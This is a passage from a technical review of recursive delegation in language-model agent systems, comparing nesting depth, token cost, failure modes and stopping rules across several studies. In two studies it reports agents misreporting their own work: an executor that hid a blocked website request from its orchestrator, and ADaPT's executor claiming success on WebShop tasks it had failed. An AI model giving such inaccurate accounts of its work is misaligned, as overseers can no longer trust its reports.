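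The measurements in the same paper are less favorable. With one level and the default four agents, SAIGE used about 2% fewer input tokens than a single agent on both the research and the everyday tasks, though it produced more output. Allowing a second level increased the number of input tokens in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 41%. A third level changed the count by less than 7% in either direction.

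The number of agents affected token use far more than depth did. With one level, raising the limit from four agents to six multiplied input tokens by 2.3 on the research tasks and 1.9 on the everyday tasks. Depth had a smaller effect partly because the experiment capped the number of agents. Without that cap, another level can add many more calls, and token use could rise much faster.

*Spine* (2026) describes a coding system that gets some of the benefits of nesting without delegation. An agent marks the start of a subtask, works on it, then closes it with a short result. The software keeps the result in the agent's context and removes the details. Subtasks can contain other subtasks, but the same agent does all the work. It still has the parent task in its context, so nobody has to write instructions for a new agent. These nested subtasks add no delegation levels, although the system can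 also delegate separately.

In an ablation on three software projects, the researchers limited this nesting to one level. They ran each version three times with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Project | Score, 1 level of nesting | Score, no limit | Cost, 1 level of nesting | Cost, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navidrome | 28.6 | 36.4 | $52.60 | $42.48 |
| ripgrep | 66.8 | 72.4 | $40.78 | $34.67 |
| Element | 27.4 | 33.7 | $91.79 | $78.87 |

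Deeper nesting gave higher scores and lower costs on all three projects. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, but the agents seem to have used the extra levels. In seven runs, each on a different project, 72.6% of model requests with a recorded depth came from more than one level down.

The researchers also built a version of OpenAI's Codex that handed subtasks to separate agents, which could delegate again. On the full benchmark of seven projects, it scored 42.4, almost the same as Spine's 42.6 and better than ordinary Codex's 38.1. But it cost $1,749.73, compared with $460.77 for Spine and $681.22 for ordinary Codex. Its average request was slightly shorter than Spine's, but it made 32,650 requests, about three quarters of them from child agents, while Spine made 8,792.

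This suggests that a hierarchy of subtasks can be useful and fairly cheap when one agent works through it, and that much of the expense of recursive delegation comes from running many separate agents. The researchers may have tuned the delegating version less carefully than their own system, since the two compete. They also didn't vary its depth limit, so it's unclear how much of the $1,749.73 came from levels beyond the first.

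## Synthetic tasks with a known nesting depth

In most depth experiments, nobody knows the best way to split the task, so a wrong answer could come from a bad split, a failed sub-call or a bad merge. Tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing a list avoid this problem because researchers know every correct step in advance, including where the splitting should stop, and can trace an error to the call where it occurred. On these tasks, even tiny trained models have recursed through dozens of levels with hardly any mistakes. However, most of those models are now obsolete, and in every case people had worked out the split beforehand.

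### Reversing a list

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al., 2022) describes a system in which one prompt breaks a task into steps and other prompts carry them out. To reverse a list of words, the model cuts the list in half, gives each half to a new call with the same task, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. It reverses lists of three words or fewer without splitting them, using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

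Khot and colleagues used prompt examples with three to five words, then tested an early version of GPT-3 on lists of 4, 6, 8 and 10 words. The recursion stopped at three words, so lists of 4 and 6 words needed one level of delegation and lists of 8 and 10 needed two. Chain-of-thought prompting alone did not generalize to longer lists at all, while the recursive system did much better.

They also wrote out the whole recursive procedure as a single chain of thought, and that failed too. This comparison is a cleaner test of delegation than most, because both versions follow the same steps and only one uses separate contexts. But the next version of GPT-3 no longer needed to split such lists to reverse them.

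In another variant, the model sets aside the first word, reverses the rest of the list and puts the first word at the end. If both variants stop at three words, a ten-word list takes seven levels this way and only two by halving. Even so, the deeper variant was more accurate on the longer lists. Perhaps a model finds it easier to take off the first word than to find the middle. If each of the three splits and merges in the halving variant succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time, and seven simpler steps beat that if each succeeds more than about 96% of the time. (The paper says that the number of calls in the halving variant grows with the logarithm of the list's length. That is true of the number of levels, but the number of calls grows in proportion to length in both variants.)

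A second task was to take the third letter of each word in a name and join the letters. GPT-3 was bad at picking out a letter by its position, so Khot and colleagues split that step further, into one call that numbers the letters and another that picks the right one. Accuracy stayed close to 100% as the names got longer, while chain-of-thought prompting got noticeably worse. All the errors they found came from leaf calls rather than the plan, which the prompt had spelled out. For example, one call returned "c" when asked for the third item in a numbered list of the letters in "Nancy".

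### Recursion of Thought

*Recursion of Thought* (Lee and Kim, 2023) went much deeper by training models to recurse. The models can write three special markers. GO opens a question, STOP closes an answer, and THINK stands in for an answer the model doesn't have yet. When the model writes THINK, a program copies the latest question into an empty context and runs the same model on it. The model can write THINK there too. When it finishes, the program puts its answer where THINK was, and the model continues in the parent context.

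For addition, the models follow the method taught in primary school. The tree shows 317 + 65, with one context per line.

```
317 + 65 = 382        root
├── 7 + 5 = 12        leaf
├── 31 + 1 = 32
│   └── 1 + 1 = 2     leaf
└── 32 + 6 = 38
    └── 2 + 6 = 8     leaf
```

1. The root asks for the sum of the last digits, 7 + 5, and writes THINK. The answer, 12, comes back.
2. Because 12 has two digits, the root carries the one by asking for 31 + 1. That call adds 1 + 1 in a context of its own, puts the 3 back in front and returns 32.
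3. The root asks for 32 + 6, which works the same way and returns 38.
4. The root writes 38, followed by the 2 from the first sum, to give 382.

The root's context holds three short questions and their answers, but not the steps that produced the answers. A call answers directly when both numbers have a single digit, so the stopping point is always clear. Each level removes one digit, so adding two 48-digit numbers takes at least 47 levels.

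A fourth marker, TAIL, covers cases where the last sub-answer is also the final answer, as when multiplication ends with a sum of partial products. No work remains in the parent call, so the program doesn't need to keep the parent's context, and a chain of these calls can continue indefinitely.

To make the training data, Lee and Kim wrote short programs that carry out each procedure and record every context, with its sub-questions and answers. They then replaced each sub-answer in the training target with THINK. The model therefore learns to write the sub-questions and combine the results, but not to guess the sub-answers.

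They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered and trained a 536,000-parameter transformer from scratch. The table shows accuracy on the largest problems they tried, alongside the accuracy of the same kind of model trained to answer immediately.

| Task | GPT-3: size | Immediate | Recursive | Tiny model: size | Immediate | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 48 digits | 85.3% | 99.5% | 64 digits | 0.0% | 100.0% |
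| Multiplication | 16 digits | 9.8% | 99.4% | 32 digits | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| Division | 16 digits | 12.3% | 98.9% | 32 digits | 4.8% | 99.9% |
| Choosing items for a knapsack | 6 items | 63.4% | 100.0% | 12 items | 43.5% | 98.8% |
| Ordering matrix multiplications | 4 matrices | 11.0% | 99.2% | 12 matrices | 2.6% | 99.6% |

The digit counts are maximums. Lee and Kim drew numbers of every length about equally often, so in the 48-digit test the shorter number in each sum averaged about 16 digits, and a typical sum needed about 16 levels rather than 47. That is still far more levels than any system used in the household or long-input experiments.

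A sum that deep opens more than 30 contexts, so 99.5% accuracy overall means each context was right about 99.98% of the time. Lee and Kim say their tasks need more than 99.9% accuracy on each subproblem, because one problem can contain hundreds or thousands of them. They tried several ways of prompting GPT-3 to do the same without training, but none gave satisfactory accuracy.

### What the separate contexts added

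Lee and Kim also trained models to write all the same steps in one context. The tiny transformer got perfect scores this way on every problem that fit in its 2,048-token window. It added numbers of up to 24 digits without error, with or without recursion. Longer additions did not fit, so recursion let this model solve larger problems but did not improve its accuracy on smaller ones. The transformer also learned to sort 64 three-digit numbers without intermediate steps, and it learned this faster than the recursive method.

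An older type of network, an LSTM, was less reliable. On additions of up to 10 digits, it averaged 79.5% with all the steps in one context and 98.6% with recursion, though the single-context scores varied widely between training runs. With longer numbers, recursion failed too:

| Maximum digits | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with recursion, addition | 99.9% | 98.6% | 87.1% | 35.8% | 12.0% |

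The transformer followed the same procedure to four times as many digits with almost no errors, so the number of levels can't by itself explain the LSTM's failure. The two networks differed in how reliably they carried out each step.

Lee and Kim scored each context separately, starting from the correct text, and counted a problem as solved only if all its contexts were right. This showed them exactly which steps failed. Because their models are deterministic, the method gives the same result as running the whole recursion and requiring every step to be correct. It also let them score each distinct context only once, which matters for tasks that repeat the same subproblems. For example, finding the longest common subsequence of two 32-digit strings would take more than 10^18 tokens if the system never reused an answer.

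GPT-3's most common mistake was to repeat a digit the wrong number of times. In the published examples, it did this while writing a sub-question. When comparing 16434 with 10116, it should have asked about 6434 and 116 but wrote 1116 for the second number. Writing sub-questions was a weak point even in this simple task. The next call can answer a wrong sub-question correctly and still return a useless result.

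The models also didn't learn a general rule for recursion. Models trained on 8-digit multiplication could not multiply 16-digit numbers, although a 16-digit problem eventually breaks down into the same single-digit steps. The first few contexts contain longer numbers than the models have seen, and the models have to copy them correctly before they can reach subproblems of a familiar length.

### Nesting and length

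A longer problem is usually a more deeply nested one in these tasks, so it's hard to tell which of the two causes errors. He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, varied them separately. (Zhiyuan He, who wrote it, is not the He of *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*.) The tasks were to evaluate true-or-false expressions, formulas whose values are truth tables, and arithmetic on three-digit numbers. Take this expression, where 1 is true and 0 is false:

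```
((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1
```

It contains four operators, so its length is four. Its nesting depth is three because the final AND depends on the result of the OR, which depends on the results inside the inner brackets.

Despite the title, the models are small GPT-2-style networks, trained only on these expressions, that must answer without writing out intermediate steps. For this comparison, He trained one on true-or-false expressions with up to five operators. The table gives its accuracy in percent on some of the combinations tested, where guessing would score 50.

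| Nesting depth | 5 operators | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 66 | 80 | 74 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 53 | 54 | 53 |
| 7 | – | – | 53 | 51 | 53 |

At a depth of seven, the model was close to guessing at every length. He reports an average correlation with accuracy of −0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length. That contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the correlations for length leave out the five-operator expressions and therefore the steep drop in accuracy just beyond the training length. Including those expressions changes the correlation for length from −0.31 to −0.60 at a depth of four and from −0.18 to −0.50 at a depth of five. Each correlation for depth is also based on only three or four points. Nesting still seems to be the larger problem, but length clearly matters too.

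He's explanation is that each layer of the network can resolve only one level of nesting, so the number of layers limits how deep an expression the network can handle. The layers do seem to work roughly in this order, as the correct answer appears in later layers when an expression is more deeply nested. But if the number of layers set the limit, an eight-layer model should handle deeper expressions than a four-layer one. In the study's comparison, their accuracy differed by at most one percentage point at every depth. The lack of deeper examples in training may be a better explanation.

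### Solving the innermost part first

He then built a loop around two small models. The *locator* marks every part of the expression that can be solved immediately because it contains only constants. The *replacer* rewrites each marked part as its value and copies everything else. The result goes back to the locator, and each round removes one level of nesting:

```
start      ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1
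round 1    (0 OR 1) AND 1
round 2    1 AND 1
round 3    1
```

The calls run one after another, and no call stays open while another runs. A task nested twelve deep therefore takes twelve rounds but no nested delegation. Delegation depth doesn't have to depend on task nesting depth if a system can work from the inside out and keep access to the whole expression.

After training on expressions nested up to five deep, the loop did better than a single model on all three tasks. At a depth of 12, it got 66.7% of the true-or-false expressions right, compared with 51.8% for the single model. On arithmetic, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the single model's accuracy was near zero by a depth of eight.

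If runs that go wrong still end on the right answer half the time, a score of 66.7% means that only about a third of the runs were correct throughout, or about 91% accuracy per round. The loop also stopped after 12 rounds, so at the greatest depth it had no spare round if the locator missed something.

When He kept the loop but removed the separate locating and replacing steps, accuracy fell to zero by a depth of eight. Repetition alone was therefore not enough; each round also had to be easy. Finding a solvable part and then rewriting a short segment is easier than rewriting the whole expression at once.

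Small differences in reliability per round become large over many rounds. He compared several ways of encoding the position of each symbol. On expressions of length 20, the best method solved 99.9% of the innermost parts, and the one he chose for the locator solved 96%. He rejected the best method because it made generating text slow. If those rates held in every round, all 12 rounds would succeed 99% of the time with the best method and 61% of the time with the chosen one.

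### When the model has to find the split

These experiments show that many levels or rounds can work when each step is small and has one correct result. The results fit the prediction that the best depth increases as splitting and merging become more reliable. A model that gets 99.98% of its steps right can recurse through dozens of levels, while one that gets 91% right does poorly after a dozen rounds.

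But in each study, people decided how to split the problem. Khot and colleagues put the split in the prompt, Lee and Kim wrote programs to generate it, and He built it into the loop. The point at which to stop splitting was also explicit, whether that was three words, single digits or an expression containing only constants. The models therefore had to follow a procedure accurately, which is a different skill from devising one.

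A research question or a software project has no standard procedure to copy. The model may ask a sub-question that is clear and answerable but leaves out something the parent needs. The parent often can't tell that the answer is wrong, whereas a sum like 7 + 5 is easy to check. Training is harder too, because no short program can generate thousands of correct examples. The parts may also depend on each other in more complicated ways than in addition, where only a carried digit passes from one column to the next. SAIGE tries to split real tasks so that almost as little passes between the parts, but on difficult command-line work its splitting brought no gain.

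The 2026 crafting experiment by Gandhi and colleagues is a useful intermediate case. Their agent usually succeeded on recipes nested more deeply than any in its training, whereas Lee and Kim's models could not handle numbers longer than those they were trained on. But each recipe lists its ingredients, so the agent can read most of how to split the task directly from the task itself.

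## What run logs show about why extra levels fail

A run log records a single run's code, sub-calls and answers, so it can show where the run went wrong. The published logs contain broken code, lost answers, runaway sub-calls and instructions that leave out something important. Almost all of these failures already happen with one level of delegation. A second level adds more places where they can happen, but there is little direct evidence of how often they happen there.

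### Where the logged cases come from

Zhang and colleagues describe four RLM runs step by step, two with GPT-5 and two with Qwen3-Coder, all with a limit of one level. Wang prints extracts from three of 160 RLM runs. All three failed; one had a limit of one level and the other two had a limit of two. Wang doesn't report how often each failure occurred or show what the same model did on the same question at the other depth.

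Hand-picked extracts like these show that a failure can happen, but showing that it happens more often at two levels would require counts from both depths on the same questions. The table therefore sorts the failures by the fewest delegation levels at which researchers have reported them.

| Failure | Fewest levels | What a second level could add |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | One | Sub-calls write code too |
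| Final answer lost or malformed | One | Nested sessions also have to mark a final answer |
| Too many sub-calls, repeated checks | One | Repetition inside repetition |
| Task passed on unchanged | Two | The failure can't occur without it |
| Task or input forgotten | One | Calls further from the original text |
| Information lost between calls | One | Another handover |

### Errors in code

A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, stops a block of code from running. Zhang and colleagues found that a much higher share of one-level runs contained at least one syntax error with Qwen3-Coder than with GPT-5, even among runs that ended with the right answer. They argue that Qwen3-Coder does worse on average at higher depth limits because its syntax errors often lead to failed outputs, and nested sessions spread the problem to the sub-calls.

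A second level of recursion plausibly hurts accuracy because sub-calls then write code too, whereas with one level only the root does. A sub-call can make syntax errors, and the parent may receive only the resulting poor answer, not the error itself.

However, the error counts come entirely from one-level runs, where errors can't have spread in this way. Many runs with errors recovered, presumably because the model saw the error message and tried again. The more code a run contains, the more likely it is to include at least one error. In the published runs, Qwen3-Coder tends to write several blocks of code per step and GPT-5 doesn't, so their error rates per block may differ less than their shares of runs with errors.

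Syntax errors also don't fully explain the scores. Qwen3-Coder averaged 43.0 over the four benchmarks with one level, 41.8 with two and 41.5 with three, a drop far too small to distinguish from chance. But with the second level, its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7 to 68.0, while its average on the other three benchmarks fell from 42.4 to 33.0, then to 32.4 with the third. Syntax errors might explain that fall, but they can't explain the rise on BrowseComp-Plus. They also can't explain the first 10 points of Qwen3-Coder's decline on CodeQA, which came between zero levels and one, before any sub-call could write code.

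The explanation may still be partly right if the damage depends on the task. Suppose that 2% of nested sessions fail. An OOLONG list of 3,200 lines, split into 32 batches, would then lose at least one batch in almost half of all runs, and a missing batch can spoil a count. A BrowseComp-Plus question might depend on only three batches of documents, and all three would be processed successfully 94% of the time. The second level could then raise accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus while lowering it on OOLONG. Counting failed nested sessions in the logs of two-level runs could test this, but the paper doesn't report how often they fail.

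### Lost and malformed answers

An RLM has one marker for a final answer written out in text and another for an answer stored in a variable, and models often misuse both. Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder runs to train a smaller model and found that 16% of turns misused the first marker and 13% misused the second. They seem to have counted these mistakes after discarding every run that scored zero, so the mistakes were common even in runs that partly succeeded. They also saw models return a plan as the final answer.

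In one run, Qwen3-Coder built an answer and then lost it. The task, from OOLONG-Pairs, was to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept.

1. The model inspected the list of 787 questions and labelled them through sub-calls, in batches of 100.
2. Its code grouped the labels by user, found 131 users who met the condition and built every possible pair, which makes 8,515.
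3. It tried to return the variable that held the pairs, but the attempt did not go through.
4. It printed some of the pairs and a few statistics to check them.
5. It started again with new sub-calls, and repeated the process five times.
6. When the system finally asked for an answer, the root wrote one itself instead of returning a stored result. The answer was wrong.

The stored pairs may not have been fully correct either, since they depended on the sub-calls' labels. But they were probably much better than what the root wrote, because writing out 8,515 pairs would take tens of thousands of tokens. The run cost $1.12, close to the $1.02 average for Qwen3-Coder on this benchmark, so the repetition may not have been unusual. Zhang and colleagues say the model often kept verifying an answer it already had. They blame the prompt, which they had not tuned for Qwen3-Coder, and the model's lack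 of training as an RLM.

Wang found a similar problem with Kimi K2. One OOLONG question required an answer in the form "Answer: number". After 20 minutes, the model returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer. The line contained the number 5, but not in the required form. This run was limited to one level, but Wang reports the same mistake at both depths.

A second level could make such mistakes more common. A plain sub-call has no final marker to misuse, because the system returns whatever text it writes. A nested RLM has to end its session correctly, and if it returns a plan or a line of code instead of an answer, its parent's program may treat that as data. For example, a loop that counts labels could skip the whole batch without raising an error. None of the published extracts shows this happening, though.

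### Too many sub-calls

In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to decide whether a 3,182-line OOLONG list contained more questions about abstract concepts or about numbers. It first wrote a function that made a separate sub-call for each line. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder makes hundreds or thousands of sub-calls on a single simple task of this kind, while GPT-5 makes about ten. Qwen3-Coder did this even though its prompt included a warning to limit sub-calls.

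The log lists 382 sub-calls for the main step. The code shown for that step processes questions in batches of 30, switches to one call per question if a batch fails, and stops after 1,000 questions. If the final answer came from this code, the model processed less than a third of the list, despite instructions not to estimate. The answer was still correct, since a large sample is often enough to tell which of two labels is more common.

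Heavy use of sub-calls is wasteful but not a reliable sign of failure. Qwen3-Coder's correct OOLONG runs averaged about 500 sub-calls. The much smaller Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls in its incorrect runs, perhaps because it kept retrying when stuck.

Extra levels don't necessarily multiply this kind of waste, because a system can't split a list of 3,182 lines into more than 3,182 one-line pieces. Repetition is a bigger danger, since it compounds with each level. If every session does its work three times, two levels of sessions do the lowest-level work nine times, and three levels do it 27 times.

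Wang describes a two-level run that might be an example. DeepSeek took 741.5 seconds on an OOLONG question but used only 11,715 tokens. Wang says the model kept launching calls to recheck answers it had already extracted, but the printed extract shows only a long answer that labels each question, tallies the labels and compares them. DeepSeek's plain model also gave long explanations instead of the required form, so the format of this answer, at least, is not evidence of a problem with recursion.

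### Passing the task on

The clearest failure that requires more than one level occurs when an agent hands its whole task to a child, which hands it to another child, and so on. Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2024) call this pattern undercommitment in *ReDel*, which presents software for building and replaying recursive agent systems. They used the software to read logs of both successful and failed runs, and found that undercommitment usually began when an agent wrongly decided that it lacked the tools for a task and assumed that its child would have them. The chain then continued until it reached the depth limit or ran out of time.

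They also found the opposite fault, overcommitment, in which an agent takes on too much itself. They estimated how common the two faults were from the shape of each run's tree. They counted a run as undercommitted if it contained a chain of at least three agents with no more than one child each, and as overcommitted if it contained two agents or fewer.

| Pattern and model | FanOutQA | TravelPlanner | WebArena |
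|---|---|---|---|
| Undercommitment, GPT-4o | 11.3% | 0.5% | 44.8% |
| Undercommitment, GPT-3.5 | 1.1% | 0% | 17.7% |
| Overcommitment, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| Overcommitment, GPT-3.5 | 40.8% | 96.7% | 54.6% |

FanOutQA consists of questions that require facts from many Wikipedia articles, TravelPlanner of requests for trip plans, and WebArena of tasks on websites, such as adding a product to a shopping cart. The stronger model delegated more, which reduced overcommitment but increased undercommitment.

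These rates are rough because the method doesn't account for what the agents wrote or whether they succeeded. The root had no tools, so a run with two agents may just involve a task that one child could handle. A chain of three might include an agent that did useful work before delegating the rest.

On WebArena, the recursive GPT-4o system completed 20.3% of tasks and a single agent completed 16.2%, even though almost half of the recursive runs matched the undercommitment pattern. If all of those runs failed, the other runs succeeded about 37% of the time. The other runs may have had easier tasks, but the system probably lost much of the potential benefit of delegation by passing work on unchanged. A limit of one level would have prevented these chains, because the root's child could not have passed the task on.

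Both models are now obsolete, and current ones may make this mistake less often. Still, it shows how a higher depth limit can directly hurt accuracy, by letting a confused agent delegate instead of attempting the task.

### Did depth make DeepSeek forget the input?

In one S-NIAH run that Wang describes, DeepSeek was allowed two levels of recursion and answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable. Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model stop using the text and answer from memory.

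The question itself, which was about the special magic numbers "for unknown", may have been faulty. S-NIAH questions normally include a made-up key, such as "fearless-affinity", and the hidden sentence gives a seven-digit number for that key. "Unknown" looks more like the default value programmers often use when a field is missing, so the test software may have failed to fill in the real key.

Such a fault would affect an RLM more than a plain model. A plain model reads the whole text, finds the only sentence about a special magic number and can return that number whatever name the question contains. An RLM might search the text for "unknown" and find nothing useful. A sub-call that receives the question with the wrong passage, or with no passage, can rely on little except what the model learned about magic numbers in training. A broken question could therefore have produced perfect scores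 for the plain model and errors for the RLM.

This is only a possibility, since Wang doesn't discuss the wording or say whether the other 19 questions had the same problem. If they did, all the RLM scores on S-NIAH are suspect, including DeepSeek's drop from 85 to 70. Comparing the logged questions with the original dataset would settle it. Until someone does, this case is weak evidence that depth makes a model forget its input.

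Zhu and colleagues observed a different kind of forgetting in shallow runs. When an agent did too much of the work itself, search results filled its context window until the system cut out the original task. The agent might then summarize whatever was left instead of answering the question. More delegation could have prevented this.

### Information lost between levels

Every handover requires choosing what to pass to the next call. In THREAD, a child receives the shared prompt and the last line its parent wrote. If the parent writes only "find the item", the child won't have the customer's size or budget. Named variables reduce this problem. The parent can write the name of a variable, such as one holding the item's attributes, and the software replaces the name with the full list before the child starts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that children can still lack useful information,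 and that a parent may not get enough information about a child's failure to correct it.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an example of the second problem in a search system where one model, the orchestrator, gives research tasks to another, the executor. For a question about GDP growth, the orchestrator assigned the executor to get figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules against automated access blocked the executor, but the executor didn't report this. The orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason.

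A single agent would have seen the error message in its own context. The study found that rephrased queries that added little new information were more common with delegation than without it, and that orchestrators trusted the executor's research less, even when their instructions described the executor as a specialist in factual questions. Other faults, such as adding unsupported details to a query, were not specific to delegation.

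Yang and colleagues argue that returning from a call at least discards its faulty working. This case complicates their argument because returning also discards evidence that the parent could use to recognise a bad result.

Passing on the parent's full conversation is risky too, because a child may act on a conclusion the parent has since replaced, even when the correct evidence is also in its context. In experiments reported in *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026), this harmed the performance of some of the smaller models. The best handover probably includes the current facts and any known obstacles, but not the whole history.

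*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which specialised agents share office work, reports three recurring delegation failures. An agent delegates without passing on needed information, doesn't delegate when it should, or delegates at the wrong time. In one case, a developer agent needed a tester to check a branch of code, but did not retry the testing task after creating the branch. Better instructions to the tester would not have helped, because the mistake was in the order of the work.

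All of these failures can happen at a single handover. A second level adds another handover, and lower-level calls can't easily recover a detail that the first call leaves out.

### How much does each handover cost?

He used a public collection of logs from multi-agent systems to estimate how often an agent misunderstands its instructions. Each run in the collection is labeled by whether it contained a coordination failure, such as an agent drifting off its task. He counted the handovers in 1,012 runs and measured how quickly the share of runs with such failures rose with the number of handovers. From this, he estimated that agents misunderstand about one set of instructions in 16.

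If these errors were independent, a system that splits its task into three parts would get all three sets of instructions right 83% of the time. With a second level, each part would split into three again, for 12 handovers in total, and the chance of getting every set right would fall to 47%.

The estimate is shaky, however. Nearly all the evidence on how failures rise with handovers comes from two of the five systems in the sample, and mostly from one. Runs that are already going badly may also involve more handovers as the agents try to recover, which would make each handover look riskier than it is, a bias he acknowledges. More importantly, the handovers were not nested levels. Many were messages between agents working in turn, so a system with no recursion could have 12 of them.

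The collection's labels apply to whole runs, so they can't show whether the first mistake occurred at the root, in a sub-call or in the handover between them. Lee and Kim avoided this problem on their synthetic tasks by scoring every context separately.

Researchers could do something similar with OOLONG, because every line in the benchmark has a known correct label. They could take a failed two-level run, replace one sub-call's labels with the correct ones, and let the root continue from there. If the final answer became correct, the bad labels had caused the failure. If it stayed wrong, there was at least one other error, in the root or another sub-call. Repeating this for one-level and two-level runs on the same questions would show which errors the second level adds and which also occur with one level.

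## How systems decide to stop, and how good the decisions are

Every decomposition system needs a way to decide when a task is small enough to do directly. Stopping too early leaves a call with more work than it can handle, and stopping too late adds calls and handovers to work that one call could have done. The best-measured rule is ADaPT's, which splits a task only after a direct attempt fails. This depends on the model detecting its own failures, and on the shopping site it probably missed more than half of them.

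### Who decides, and on what information

The table compares the main rules. The last column is partly inference, because few studies count both kinds of mistake.

| Rule | Who or what decides | Information available | More likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The experimenter or user, before the run | Nothing about the particular subtask | Either, depending on the number |
| Failed attempt (ADaPT) | The call that made the attempt | What happened when it tried | Stopping too early, after a false report of success |
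| Judgement in advance (ROMA) | A separate model call | The wording of the task | Either, depending on its instructions |
| Executable action (ReCAP) | A comparison with the actions the environment allows | The available actions | Splitting for too long |
| Worked examples (THREAD) | The model, following its prompt | The examples and the current subtask | Splitting easy tasks the way the examples do |
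| Learned token (Recursion of Thought) | The trained model | Patterns in its training data | Either, on unfamiliar problems |
| Two kinds of call (RLM) | The parent call | What it has seen of the input, and advice in the prompt | Either |

Most systems combine a cap with one of the other rules, so the cap matters only in runs that the other rule has not already stopped.

ReCAP (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) has the simplest stopping test. It keeps splitting the first subtask on its list until that subtask is a single action the environment can carry out, such as picking up a lettuce. This prevents any leaf from being too large, but it also breaks up sequences that a model could have handled in one go. The extra splitting does less harm in ReCAP than it would elsewhere, because all its levels share one conversation. The test also needs a known set of actions, like the one in a kitchen simulator,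 which research questions lack.

In the earlier worked example with errors, stopping one level short of the best depth lowered accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points, while going one level past it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7. The main drawback of the extra level was the expense of roughly twice as many calls. Real systems can lose more accuracy from an extra level, as SAIGE did on everyday tasks, where a second level lowered the score by up to 9 points.

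### Waiting for a failure

The table lists success rates alongside the depths that ADaPT used on the crafting tasks. ADaPT was limited to three levels of delegation, and Prasad and colleagues recorded the depth only for successful runs.

| Recipe nesting | Success, executor alone | Success, ADaPT | Average depth used, in ADaPT's count | In delegation levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 78.2% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
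| 3 | 1.8% | 38.7% | 2.8 | 1.8 |

ADaPT went deeper on the harder recipes without any information about their nesting, but part of the increase in average depth arises because more of the easier recipes needed no splitting. If ADaPT directly solved the same 26.9% of two-deep recipes as the executor alone, about a third of its successes there involved no splitting, and the rest averaged 1.4 levels. On three-deep recipes, nearly every success required splitting, and those that did averaged 1.9 levels. Among successful runs that split, the difference was therefore about half a level.

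The averages also leave out failed runs, which were 22% of runs on the two-deep recipes and 61% on the three-deep ones. A failed run will often reach the cap, because the controller keeps splitting a step that keeps failing. If every failed run had used all three levels, the averages over all runs would be 1.4 and 2.5. The published averages therefore describe the depth that was enough when ADaPT succeeded rather than its typical depth.

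One published run shows the benefit of trying first. The agent needed diorite, which had to be crafted because it was not directly available. The executor inferred this and crafted it within a single call, so the controller never split the step. A rule based on the recipe's structure would have started another call to craft the diorite.

### When the system misses its own failures

ADaPT's controller relies solely on the executor's own report to detect a failed attempt. To check these reports, Prasad and colleagues compared the share of runs that the system counted as successful with the share that succeeded according to the environment. The system slightly overestimated its success rate on ALFWorld and TextCraft, and overestimated it by more than 30 percentage points on WebShop.

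The difference may arise because an item in the crafting game is either in the agent's inventory or not, while a product can meet only part of a request. For example, a model asked for a grey sofa under $300 with fast delivery might accept one that arrives slowly.

ADaPT actually succeeded on 44% of the WebShop test requests. If it overstated its success equally on these requests, at least 30 of the 56 failures in every 100 runs ended with a report of success. A higher depth cap could not have helped those runs, because the controller would not have used the extra levels. A more reliable check might have made extra levels more useful on WebShop. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a separate verifier or better-calibrated self-assessment.

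Even the good agreement on the other two benchmarks is limited evidence. The agreement is between overall rates, so false reports of success and failure can cancel out. It also covers only the final outcome, while the controller relies on a report after every step. A false report of failure on a small step would cause unnecessary splitting but might not change the final score.

### What it costs to try first

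A failed attempt uses up calls before any splitting starts. In the clean mug errand, the executor can take up to 20 rounds on the whole task and another 20 on finding the mug before the controller splits the search by location. Failed attempts also don't necessarily improve the next plan. On WebShop, the planner receives information on which earlier tasks failed, but not on why.

Trying a task directly before splitting it saves money only if the direct attempt succeeds often enough. Suppose a split produces three steps, each of which costs as much as one attempt at the whole task. Always splitting then costs as much as three attempts. Trying first costs as much as one attempt if it succeeds and four if it fails, so it is cheaper on average only if the direct attempt succeeds more than a third of the time.

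By this rough measure, trying first with GPT-3.5 would save money on ALFWorld (where it solved 43% of tasks alone), nearly break even on WebShop (32%) and cost more on TextCraft (19%). Smaller steps may well be cheaper than a full attempt, which would favor splitting immediately. But a stronger model succeeds directly more often. GPT-4 solved most ALFWorld games without delegation, so always splitting would usually have added unnecessary work.

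Differences in the number of calls also complicate the comparison between adaptive and fixed plans. Plan-and-execute often made fewer calls than ADaPT, and the "try again" baseline made about as many but never split the task. Neither baseline shows how a fixed plan would do with the same number of calls as ADaPT. A fairer baseline would make one plan at the start, then retry its failed steps until it had made as many calls as ADaPT.

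### Judging a task before trying it

ROMA's Atomizer, a separate model call, labels each task as atomic or not before the system attempts it. Atomic tasks go to an executor. Other tasks go to a planner, which divides them into subtasks, and each subtask then goes through the Atomizer too.

*ROMA* includes the full Atomizer prompt from its creative-writing tests. A task counts as atomic only if it meets all five conditions:

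1. It asks for one answer, document or other product.
2. One executor can produce that in a single pass, by thinking, searching or writing.
3. No step depends on the result of another, including in a hidden chain of lookups.
4. It does not ask for several outputs or formats.
5. It requires no outside action, such as making a booking or running a test.

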